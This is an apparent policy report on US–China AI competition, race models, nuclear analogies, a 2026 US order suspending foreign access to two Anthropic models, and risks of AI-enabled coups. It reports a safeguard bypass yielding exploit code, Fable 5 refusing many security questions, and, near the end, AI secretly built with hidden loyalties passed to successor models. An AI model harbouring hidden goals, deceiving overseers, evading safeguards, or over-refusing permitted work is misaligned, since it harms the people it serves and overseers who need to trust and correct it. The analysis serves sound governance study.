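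Let p be the probability, as the United States sees it, that China will hold back. Holding back is worth 10p to the United States, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is therefore better whenever p is more than 1/9, or about 11%, so even very imperfect inspections could make an agreement worthwhile.

The result depends heavily on the value assigned to racing alone and winning, which is 2 here. Aschenbrenner would put it much higher, because he expects an American victory to protect freedom. If the value were 9, the United States would need to be more than 50% confident that China was holding back before holding back itself. Above 10, it would race whatever China did. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how good winning would be, which better inspections cannot settle.

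Katzke and Futerman give another example that is less favourable to restraint. A country sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that its rival will build one if the country stops. It goes ahead because stopping looks more dangerous. Inspections would change its decision only if they reduced the risk of the rival building one to below 10%.

### How a race makes developers careless

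*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of teams that can get ahead by neglecting safety. Each team has a random ability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of ability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, which works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

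A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, and if e is 0, it does not care who wins.

By giving up a little safety, a team gains a slightly better chance of winning but accepts a slightly higher chance of disaster if it does win. It stops cutting when the gain and the loss balance. When n teams know nothing about anyone's ability, including their own, this happens at

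s = μ / (e × n)

or at full safety if the answer is 1 or more. Suppose μ is 2 and e is 1. Two teams would take every precaution, because 2 / (1 × 2) is 1. Five teams would choose a safety level of 2/5, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. Each of the five has a smaller chance of winning, so it worries less about what happens if it wins, but a small advantage in speed is worth as much to it as before.

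Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know more. With the same μ and e, the chances of disaster are as follows.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% |

Information about who is ahead does harm because teams use it to decide when to take risks. A team that learns it is weak can win only by cutting corners, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts corners to stay ahead.

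Extra teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own ability and ability matters far more than cutting corners. With μ at 6 and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams cut corners in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

The teams in this model choose once and cannot make deals. Newer models let competitors adjust their speed as they go. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes one by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two companies share the risk of a disaster and find it harder to keep to a slow pace if they can hide what their AI can do. Inspections could therefore be harmful in a short race with no agreement but essential to a long period of restraint.

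### Whether a wide lead ends the race

The 2013 model also supports the main reply to these critics. When every team knows everyone's ability, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the second team, Δ:

s = Δ / e

again with a maximum of 1. If e is 1, a lead of 0.25 leaves a 75% chance of disaster, while a lead of 1 removes the danger completely. The second team gives up trying to win by cutting corners, so the leader can afford to be careful. This is close to Aschenbrenner's argument for a two-year lead. A 2022 model by Stafford and colleagues also finds closely matched competitors particularly dangerous, according to Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI.

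But the formula also includes enmity, e. If e is 0.5, a lead of 0.5 is enough for complete safety. If the leader's bid for dominance frightens its rival and raises e to 1, the leader needs twice the lead to be equally safe. The second team could also be another American company, in which case a lead over China would not help.

The model leaves out sabotage, theft and war, and it assigns each team's lead at the start. In practice, the United States would have to extend its current lead, six to nine months, to perhaps two years while China watched. China would have the most reason to interfere during that time.

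A follower may not become more careful as it falls behind, either. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose between safe and unsafe development in a game of at least five rounds, without knowing which round would be the last. Falling behind made players more likely to choose unsafe development. A laboratory game is weak evidence about governments, but it suggests a risk that the 2013 model leaves out by assuming that only the winner can cause a disaster. An AI laboratory in second place could also lose control of a dangerous model or publish its weights.

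### Promises a rival could believe

A leader could also try to reassure its rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, which the paper calls "trampling". The paper does not assume that AI will make trampling possible, because the problem arises if China merely fears that it might. Researchers disagree widely about how likely such fears are to cause a war.

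Rivals would take little reassurance from the fact that private companies build American AI. Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program, which beat the world's best players at the board game Go, as an extension of American state power.

A promise of restraint is hard to believe because it has to bind a future United States that may be far more powerful than the one that made it, and because it has to survive changes of leader or in what a leader wants. Suppose an aggressive government would gain 100 from dominating its rivals. If the penalty for breaking its promise were 30, it would still come out 70 ahead, and the penalty would have to be at least 100 to stop it.

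A government cannot prove its good intentions by spending money in advance. The money is gone whether or not the government keeps its word, so spending it does not affect that later choice. An aggressive government would also be willing to pay to avoid being attacked while it prepared.

Patell and Guest look for measures that would change what the United States could gain, or what it could do.

| Measure | How it would reassure rivals | Main weakness |
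|---|---|---|
| Public promises | Breaking them would damage America's reputation | A dominant country might not care |
| Rules built into AI models | The models would refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty | Users often get round such rules, and developers could train a new model without them |
| More power for Congress | The president would have to consult it before a first strike | A new law would need to cover covert action and attacks that use no soldiers |
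| Chips held abroad | A third country could destroy them if America attacked | The United States might seize them first |
| Purely defensive weapons | They would fire only after an enemy attack | Rivals would have to check that America had no others |
| Automatic shutdown | An American first strike would disable important American systems | An enemy could trigger it with false evidence |

The first three are possible now but weak. The rest could be much stronger, but they require new technology or a surrender of sovereignty that Patell and Guest consider very unlikely today. Holding chips abroad is the most practical of these, because American companies could keep using them remotely. Plan A's data centres in Mongolia and Canada rely on the same idea.

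Weak measures might still be enough if China is unsure what will happen. Suppose China rates the harm from a war at 30 and the harm from domination at 100. Attacking then makes sense only if Beijing puts the chance of domination above 30%. Domination requires AI to make it possible, the United States to get that AI first, and an American government to use it to dominate China. If Beijing thinks each of these is 60% likely once the others before it have happened, the overall chance is about 22%, and it waits. If American progress convinces Beijing that the first two will happen, the chance rises to 60%, and attacking makes sense.

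These figures are only illustrative, but they show why reassuring rivals gets harder as a lead grows. Modest promises might prevent a war while nobody knows whether dominance is possible. They would probably not be enough once the United States was clearly about to achieve it, which is when Aschenbrenner would offer his deal.

### How Beijing has responded so far

Chinese officials condemn American controls on AI but also say they want to work with Washington on the dangers of AI. On 17 November 2026, the day after the United States restricted remote access to advanced chips, a foreign ministry spokesperson called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote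 access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). In October, the ministry had objected to an order that American civilian agencies stop using Chinese AI, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

Two days after the threat of countermeasures, Xi Jinping met Trump in Shenzhen. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He had already rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

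The United States and China have agreed on a few things. In September they set up regular talks on AI's risks and benefits (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). After the Shenzhen meeting, U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi both wanted humans always to take part in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026).

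Xi's call for caution may be sincere, but a country that is behind also gains if the leading country slows down. China's preparations at home are somewhat better evidence of sincerity. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the same dangers that worry Anthropic's researchers.

So far, China has responded to American pressure mainly with trade threats and efforts to become self-sufficient. Asia Times (2026) describes a consensus in China that further restrictions will push Chinese companies to build their own AI industry, and reports that China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries by July. If the United States tries to shut China out, China has more reason to supply those countries, which could speed up the spread of AI.

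The Shenzhen meeting is some evidence against Jeffrey Ding's warning that tighter chip controls would damage cooperation on safety, since the talks went ahead days after a new chip rule. But a chip rule is much less threatening than an attempt to gain a decisive strategic advantage, so China's mild response to the rule is weak evidence about how it would respond to such an attempt.

### What the American nuclear monopoly achieved

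The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one. That lead of just over four years was several times as long as its present lead in AI.

The American nuclear monopoly did not let Washington set terms for Moscow. In mid-1948 the United States had only about 50 bombs, and the Soviet Union had a huge army in Europe. That June, Stalin blockaded West Berlin even though he had no bomb. American intelligence also misjudged how long the monopoly would last. In July 1949, the month before the Soviet test, the CIA thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953.

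Spies had helped shorten the lead. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave Moscow the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy. According to Hatz, the philosopher Toby Ord concludes from this history that even security as tight as the wartime project's would not keep the main ideas behind advanced AI secret. Rival teams would stay close behind, leaving little time for safety research.

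The Soviet Union responded to America's nuclear monopoly by stealing and copying, and did not attack the American project. This supports Katzke and Futerman's prediction about theft more than their prediction about war. But few governments knew about the Manhattan Project before Hiroshima, and nobody expected an atomic bomb to make its owner invulnerable forever.

#### Russell's threat and Baruch's offer

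The British philosopher Bertrand Russell argued between 1945 and 1948 that only a world authority with sole control of atomic weapons could prevent a nuclear war. He wanted the United States and its allies to press the Soviet Union to join while America still had a monopoly on the bomb, and to threaten war if it refused. Russell expected Stalin to give in. If Stalin refused, Russell thought a war then would be less terrible than one after both sides had the bomb.

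Aschenbrenner's plan is similar, since it would use a temporary advantage to obtain a lasting settlement. Russell has so far been wrong that war was otherwise almost inevitable. The risk he feared was real, since the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. But a threat in 1948 might have started a war that turned out to be avoidable.

In June 1946, Bernard Baruch, the American representative at a United Nations commission, instead proposed an international authority that would control all dangerous nuclear work and inspect every country. No government could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs, but only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bombs first and refused to give up its veto, and the plan failed.

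Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They expect rivals to take the same view of any AI agreement that locks in one country's advantage. Aschenbrenner's deal would face this objection, because it would require China to accept limits while the United States kept its superior AI.

A fairer offer might have failed too. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose work Hatz also reviews, blame several other causes, including growing Cold War tension, American secrecy and domestic politics.

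#### The ally Washington shut out

American secrecy also pushed Britain, an ally, into building its own bomb. British scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project, and in 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill secretly agreed that the two countries would continue to cooperate after the war. Most members of Congress knew nothing of this agreement when Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 (the McMahon Act), which stopped the government from sharing information about nuclear weapons with any other country.

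American secrecy delayed Britain by a few years, but Britain decided in January 1947 to build a bomb alone and tested it in October 1952. It tested hydrogen bombs in 1957. Congress then changed the law to allow the United States to share weapons designs, but only with allies that had already made "substantial progress" on their own. In July 1958 the two governments signed an agreement to resume sharing designs, which rewarded Britain for building its own weapons.

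The secrecy was partly justified, since Fuchs had come to Los Alamos with the British team. But the episode suggests that cutting off an ally can create another independent producer. Britain lacks the chips to build frontier AI independently today, though a consortium of middle powers might be able to.

#### The treaty of 1968

France tested a bomb in 1960. China, which had early help from America's main rival, the Soviet Union, tested one in 1964. By then, four countries besides the United States had the bomb, despite nearly two decades of American nuclear superiority.

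The United States worked with its rival, the Soviet Union, to create the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. The two countries submitted identical drafts in 1967, and the treaty opened for signature in July 1968. The Soviet Union wanted above all to keep the bomb out of West German hands. The United States dropped a plan for a NATO nuclear fleet that would have included West German crews. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, they would get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers would work towards disarmament.

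Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could devastate the other and both gained from keeping nuclear weapons from other countries. The United States still had about three times as many warheads as the Soviet Union that year. This lead did not prevent agreement, probably because it no longer threatened the Soviet Union's survival.

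American power helped slow the spread of nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan had less need for them because the United States had promised to defend both countries, and in the 1970s Washington pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon secret weapons programmes. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Only nine have them today, though nobody can tell how many would have built them without the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This record supports American leadership through alliances, backed by a deal with Moscow, but gives little support to the idea that a monopoly lets its owner stop proliferation.

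### Where AI differs from nuclear weapons

A country that steals a bomb design still has to spend years producing the material for a bomb. The Soviet Union needed four years to catch up even with excellent spies. Stolen model weights are ready to run, so a rival that takes them might catch up in days. Hatz reports that publishing a model's weights has no direct nuclear equivalent, and that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive.

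Governments also owned the first nuclear programmes. The 1946 law could cut Britain off because the American government controlled the factories, the material and the research. Private companies, by contrast, build frontier AI, sell it around the world and employ staff from many countries. Washington can order them to stop, but that would interrupt a business that foreign customers already depend on.

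Civilian use may be the most serious difference between AI and nuclear technology for an agreement. The 1968 treaty could offer countries nuclear power without giving them bombs, because inspectors can check what happens to the fuel. Nobody can separate AI's useful skills from its dangerous ones as cleanly, so sharing the benefits means sharing some of the danger. Katzke and Futerman accept that arms control is unlikely to work for AI in general. They are more hopeful about superintelligence, since training it would require the largest data centres and no economy depends on it yet. They admit that this would change if developers could spread the training across many sites or use far fewer chips.

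After Hiroshima, governments also knew what an atomic bomb could do. Several works in Hatz's review point out that countries have no comparable agreement about AI's dangers.

The closest parallel to 1968 is the interest the United States and China share in keeping powerful AI away from terrorists and criminals. In May 2026, Bessent said that talks with China would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to groups outside government control, according to Quartz (2026). Such a deal would not require either country to dominate the other. But Beijing would have to restrain Chinese companies that have won much of their foreign following by giving their models away. That would be a larger concession than the Soviet Union made in 1968, since it had no export business in nuclear weapons to give up.

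## What happened when Washington restricted foreign access in June 2026

In June 2026 the Commerce Department cut every foreigner off from two American AI models with only a letter. By contrast, it took an Act of Congress in 1946 to bar the sharing of nuclear weapons secrets with any foreign country, even Britain. The AI cutoff is the clearest test so far of nationally controlled access, because people around the world were already using one of the models.

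Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing. At 5:21pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring any foreign person to have a licence to use either model. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), the company had 90 minutes to comply.

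The restriction also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

### The security concern

The order followed a report that researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws for them and written code showing how to exploit one. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Amazon's chief executive reportedly took the findings to the Treasury Secretary, and that the letter followed within about 24 hours.

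Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* said the company would comply but called the order a misunderstanding. The government's letter had given no details of the concern. Anthropic then tested a range of weaker models, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that all of them could produce the same exploit code that Amazon had shown Fable 5 could produce. The models included Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from China's Moonshot AI. If that is right, the order did not deny attackers this capability, because they could have used Kimi K2.7, which Washington had no power to switch off.

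Anthropic had an interest in calling the problem minor. *Who pulls the plug* (2026), a commentary by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, finds Anthropic's position awkward because the company had promoted the underlying model as exceptionally dangerous and then dismissed a flaw in its safeguards as trivial. Both claims could be true if Amazon's method reached only a small part of what the model can do.

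A stronger argument for the order is that someone might next have found a method that defeats the model's safeguards broadly. Anthropic itself expects this to happen eventually, and the model can exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Matthew Ferren, a former Defense Department official, mentions a second reported worry in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War*, that unauthorised people had gained access to restricted models. But the main technical change before the government relented was a new filter against Amazon's particular method, which does little about either danger.

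The Commerce Department had people who could have judged Amazon's report. Its testing centre, CAISI, has examined Fable 5's safeguards as they were before and after the repair, and Anthropic says the centre's researchers consider both versions extraordinarily strong. Anthropic had also given the government a preview before launch. Yet in late July Rasser found it unclear whether any third party had checked Amazon's claims before Lutnick acted on them.

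### How access came back

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. These were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The letter also restored access for their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Fable 5 remained unavailable, as Constantin (2026) reported in *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*. Mythos 5 returned first even though it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, which would make sense if officials trusted known users more than they trusted filters.

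OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, in much the same way that day without a public order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials had asked OpenAI to start with vetted partners. OpenAI told the government who those partners were and called the arrangement a short-term step.

The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick wrote on X that officials had spent two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests. The new filter blocks Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

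Anthropic made several commitments at the same time, some of which extended work it was already doing:

- Government testers will get earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them.
- Officials will hear quickly about serious ways round those safeguards, and will see the company's reports on misuse before publication.
- Anthropic will provide staff and compute for joint security research.
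- It will work with the government and other companies on a voluntary testing standard.

HSF Kramer also noticed that Anthropic's privacy policy now allows it to collect information about users' citizenship and nationality, presumably so that it could obey a similar order without shutting out Americans. The next restriction would then do less harm to the United States, and the government would have one less reason to end it quickly, because far fewer American voters and companies would complain.

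### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which the department sends privately to tell a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department regularly sends such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China. The department had never used one to cover every foreigner.

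Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds the letter cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the government some factual basis for the second ground, but that ground is a poor explanation for requiring a licence for a programmer in Canada.

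Both grounds also require an export. When someone in London asks Fable 5 a question, the model stays on Anthropic's computers. The department's lawyers can point to the "deemed export" concept, under which releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as sending it to that person's home country. But they would still have to show that answering a question releases the model's technology.

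The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers this a stretch, because a user never sees the model's weights, design or source code. The department's own export bureau said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. Congress is also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau regulate remote access. Mayer Brown takes this as a sign that the bureau does not already have that power.

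The government's best answer may be distillation. If a Chinese laboratory can copy a model's abilities by asking it enough questions, then access does give away some of the technology. The Harvard Law Review replies that programmers can sometimes reconstruct the source code of ordinary software from the finished program, yet the regulations do not treat showing a foreigner the finished program as a deemed export. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because reconstructing source code is slow and difficult, whereas American agencies say that distillation significantly shortens the development of rival models.

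Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested a different theory, that a single answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item. This theory would fit the fear of misuse better because it depends on what the model tells people. But the letter named the two models and did not identify any dangerous answers or the items they might help to make.

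The law is clearer about weights. According to the Harvard Law Review, giving them to a foreigner would probably be a release. The government's legal power is therefore strongest over weights, which nobody can retrieve once they are shared, and most doubtful over a paid service, which the owner can switch off at any time.

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, sued the US government, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It dropped the case after access returned, so the court never decided it. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), one of Legion's lawyers warns that every company building on American AI faces the same threat until there are clear rules.

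Anthropic chose to negotiate. HSF Kramer suggests that other companies may also get faster results by negotiating than by suing, which is sensible advice for a business that is losing customers every day. But negotiating also lets the department use a doubtful power repeatedly without a court ruling on it, as long as each restriction ends first.

### What the shutdown cost, and whom

| Group | What they lost | When access returned |
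|---|---|---|
| American customers | Fable 5, although the order did not apply to them | 1 July |
| Foreign customers | Fable 5 | 1 July |
| Anthropic's foreign employees | Both models | From 26 June for Mythos 5 |
| American cyber defenders | Mythos 5 | From 26 June, for approved organisations |
| Foreign cyber defenders | Mythos 5, or the prospect of it | Anthropic was still negotiating on 30 June |

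Most customers could tolerate the loss because Anthropic's other models kept running, and they could switch to Opus 4.8 with somewhat worse results. Businesses still had to find out where they were using the banned models, even if they were wholly American firms with one British engineer. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised them to trace every internal tool that might send requests to those models, directly or through a supplier, and to check which foreign employees could use each tool.

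Ferren worries most about the harm to cyber defenders. The White House had previously encouraged American companies to use advanced AI to repair as much software as possible before adversaries had similar tools. Ferren estimates that China's leading models are three to eight months behind, so an 18-day interruption used up between 7% and 20% of the head start. The loss was probably smaller, because Anthropic said the order did not affect its older models, and Fable 5 refused so many security questions that defenders could not have done much with it. Ferren would rather give defensive tools to as many people as possible, even if some attackers get them too.

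Allies lost confidence in American AI as well as access to it. The ban treated British and EU customers no better than anyone else outside the United States. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly told G7 leaders that it showed the danger of relying on American models. Ferren thinks such doubts undermine the US government's export drive, since countries will not choose American AI over Chinese AI if Washington may withdraw it without warning. Mishcon de Reya points out that a quarrel between an American company and its own government would be enough to cut off access again, even without American hostility towards other countries.

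These warnings do not show that customers moved to domestic or Chinese models. Anthropic's older models were the easiest substitute, and British firms had no domestic model as capable as Fable 5. Even the American companies that the House chairs criticised in November for using Chinese models had chosen them for their price, quality and flexibility. An ally that wants to be independent also needs years to build data centres and train engineers, so a change in government policy could take a long time to affect which models customers choose.

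### The government's defence

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the order before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he denied the order was based on a phone call from Amazon and said it rested on the government's own assessment of the risks. When a member asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said CAISI was responsible for such work. He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order and said the law did not require them to.

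The main advantage of this procedure is speed. If Fable 5 really had been helping criminals break into hospitals, waiting for several departments to agree could have been disastrous. A mistaken shutdown can be reversed, and this one ended in less than three weeks. That argument works for an occasional emergency, but it would be much less convincing if officials acted on every narrow flaw. Anthropic doubts that any company can make safeguards without one, and it argued that such a standard would stop nearly all new releases.

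The episode is poor evidence about whether such orders slow proliferation. Nobody can know how many attacks, if any, the order prevented in those 18 days. It also covered only models that ran on computers under American companies' control, so it did not stop anyone from using an open-weight model they already had. A longer ban might have denied Chinese laboratories some material for distillation, but they could still have queried other American models.

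Members of both parties criticised how the government had acted. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that officials were making major policy through private letters instead of writing rules that apply equally to everyone. The bureau wants to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, and Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should be examining the bureau's policies rather than paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that more regulation does not necessarily mean more national security.

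### Rasser's review agency

Martijn Rasser, a technology policy analyst, thinks the United States needs an option between ignoring a security problem and shutting a model down. He proposes an agency, created by statute, to assess the security risks of frontier models, with emergency powers designed for that purpose. It would need adequate funding and protection from undue influence by the companies it oversees. In time, allied governments could recognise one another's assessments.

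One objection is that companies or politicians would end up controlling the agency. Rasser replies that this is already happening without an agency, since one company's unverified claim about another's product led to a worldwide shutdown. Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models but also develops its own. Some people also suspected a political motive, because the Pentagon had earlier labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A judge has since called that decision retaliation, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. Rasser does not rely on that suspicion, and argues that even sound evidence needs a proper process.

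In the June case, an agency could have reproduced Amazon's finding, compared Fable 5 with weaker models, and told Anthropic to improve its filter while customers kept using the model. Anthropic did roughly this anyway, but only after the shutdown. If allies recognized each other's test results, a British business could also avoid losing access over a flaw that Britain's own testers considered minor.

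Rasser's plan would be harder to carry out in a true emergency, when the agency would have to judge a new danger in hours. The agency would need experts who already knew the model, and those people can earn far more at the companies they would be inspecting. A president could still pressure its leaders. But a published finding with reasons would give Congress and the courts something to examine, which Lutnick's letter did not. The department never released that letter, and the public read it only because Bloomberg obtained a copy.

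Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, under a transparent law based on technical facts. The company would benefit from rules that also bound its competitors, but that is no reason to reject them. Rasser insists that OpenAI, Google, xAI, Amazon and Meta should all face the same procedure.

### The rules that followed

An executive order of 2 June, ten days before the shutdown, had already set up a gentler procedure, inviting developers to let officials examine certain advanced models for up to 30 days before release. It expressly created no licensing requirement. Kessler said in July that he expected more rules on model releases, and reminded companies that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary procedure. HSF Kramer had already questioned how voluntary it was.

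The department's November rule restricted chips rather than the use of models. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold for requiring a licence at the equivalent of roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips serving Chinese companies, which is far fewer than a frontier training run needs. Because the licence applies to supplying a physical product, the department doesn't have to prove that remote use is itself an export.

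The rule also gave data centres that already served such customers 90 days to obtain a licence, whereas Anthropic had been given 90 minutes' notice. The rule took effect on publication, but its text is public and the public can comment until January 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with helping to write it.

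The same rule removed the January 2025 export classification for model weights, which the Trump administration had never enforced. Five months earlier, in June, the department had treated a foreigner's question to a hosted model as subject to export control. Officials can still send another private letter, but a company now has less written law to help it determine in advance which models it may share abroad.

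### The cryptography request

Early in December the government tried to restrict research before it led to a product. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), the National Security Agency, which protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones, asked the two companies to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. The companies had already told the government about weaknesses their AI had found.

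The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

Officials were in a better position than in June, because the companies told them about the problem before the details were public and few organisations know more about codes than the NSA. But the NSA also has a conflict of interest. It intercepts messages, so it can exploit a weakness until someone repairs it, and the public might want someone else to help decide how long to keep a weakness secret. A request also leaves even less to challenge in court than a letter, and people outside the government and the companies learned of this request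 from a newspaper.

In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. She argues that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The government could switch off Fable 5 because it ran on computers Anthropic controlled, but a method for breaking a code can fit in an email, and a researcher elsewhere may find it independently. A pause by two American companies would not stop that researcher and could delay work on stronger codes to replace the weak ones.

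## The danger of concentrated power, weighed against misuse

The Commerce Department's June order lasted 18 days and left most AI available. A government that wanted to hold back dangerous capabilities for years would need far more power over its own companies and citizens. The officials in charge would also have the AI they were withholding from everyone else, and could use it to stay in office.

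### How exclusive access could weaken the checks on a leader

Forethought's April 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how one person or a small group could use advanced AI to take over a state, even an established democracy. The report considers AI that outperforms the best human experts at strategy, hacking, weapons design and public administration, along with robots that could replace soldiers. At the time, many researchers thought such AI could plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

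More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. Some needed only a few battalions because other forces stayed out. Coups are rare in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their fellow soldiers to be. Forethought thinks AI could weaken this protection in three ways.

#### AI that is loyal to a leader

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them can refuse an order, leak it or carry it out slowly. If AI replaced them, a leader would no longer need their consent.

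This could happen without a plot. An army in a hurry might buy robots that follow both the law and the head of state, without anyone deciding which comes first when the two conflict. A company might train its AI engineers to obey any legal instruction, because stricter rules would slow the work. A popular president might demand that AI in government offices put presidential directives first. Each of these leaders has real authority, so it is hard to say exactly when an AI should refuse. In a constitutional crisis, for example, different authorities may disagree about what is legal.

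#### Hidden loyalties

An AI could also appear to serve an institution while secretly working for someone else. Forethought thinks the head of a leading AI project is the person most likely to arrange this. If AI systems did most of the project's research, its head could order them to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to later ones. The army might eventually buy a system that had become disloyal long before military inspectors saw it.

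Researchers have already trained models that hide a goal until they can act on it. In 2025 these deceptions were crude, and secretly corrupting a major model would have taken a lot of skilled work that colleagues would probably have noticed. Automating research would remove many of those colleagues. Inspectors might still detect the tampering, but probably not if the project's AI was much better than theirs.

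#### Exclusive access

Rising costs and government centralisation could leave fewer projects with access to the best AI. Within each project, fewer employees would have access to the most dangerous capabilities, but a chief executive or president could claim an exemption. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and those months would matter more if AI were improving itself.

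Measures against misuse create the danger of concentrated power. Restrictions that keep an AI model that can hack away from criminals also keep it away from opposition parties, journalists and judges. If only the president's staff could use the best AI for political strategy or legal analysis, the president would have an advantage over every institution meant to check the presidency.

Forethought thinks the three dangers reinforce one another. For instance, exclusive access to the best research AI would help a leader design hidden loyalties that nobody outside could detect.

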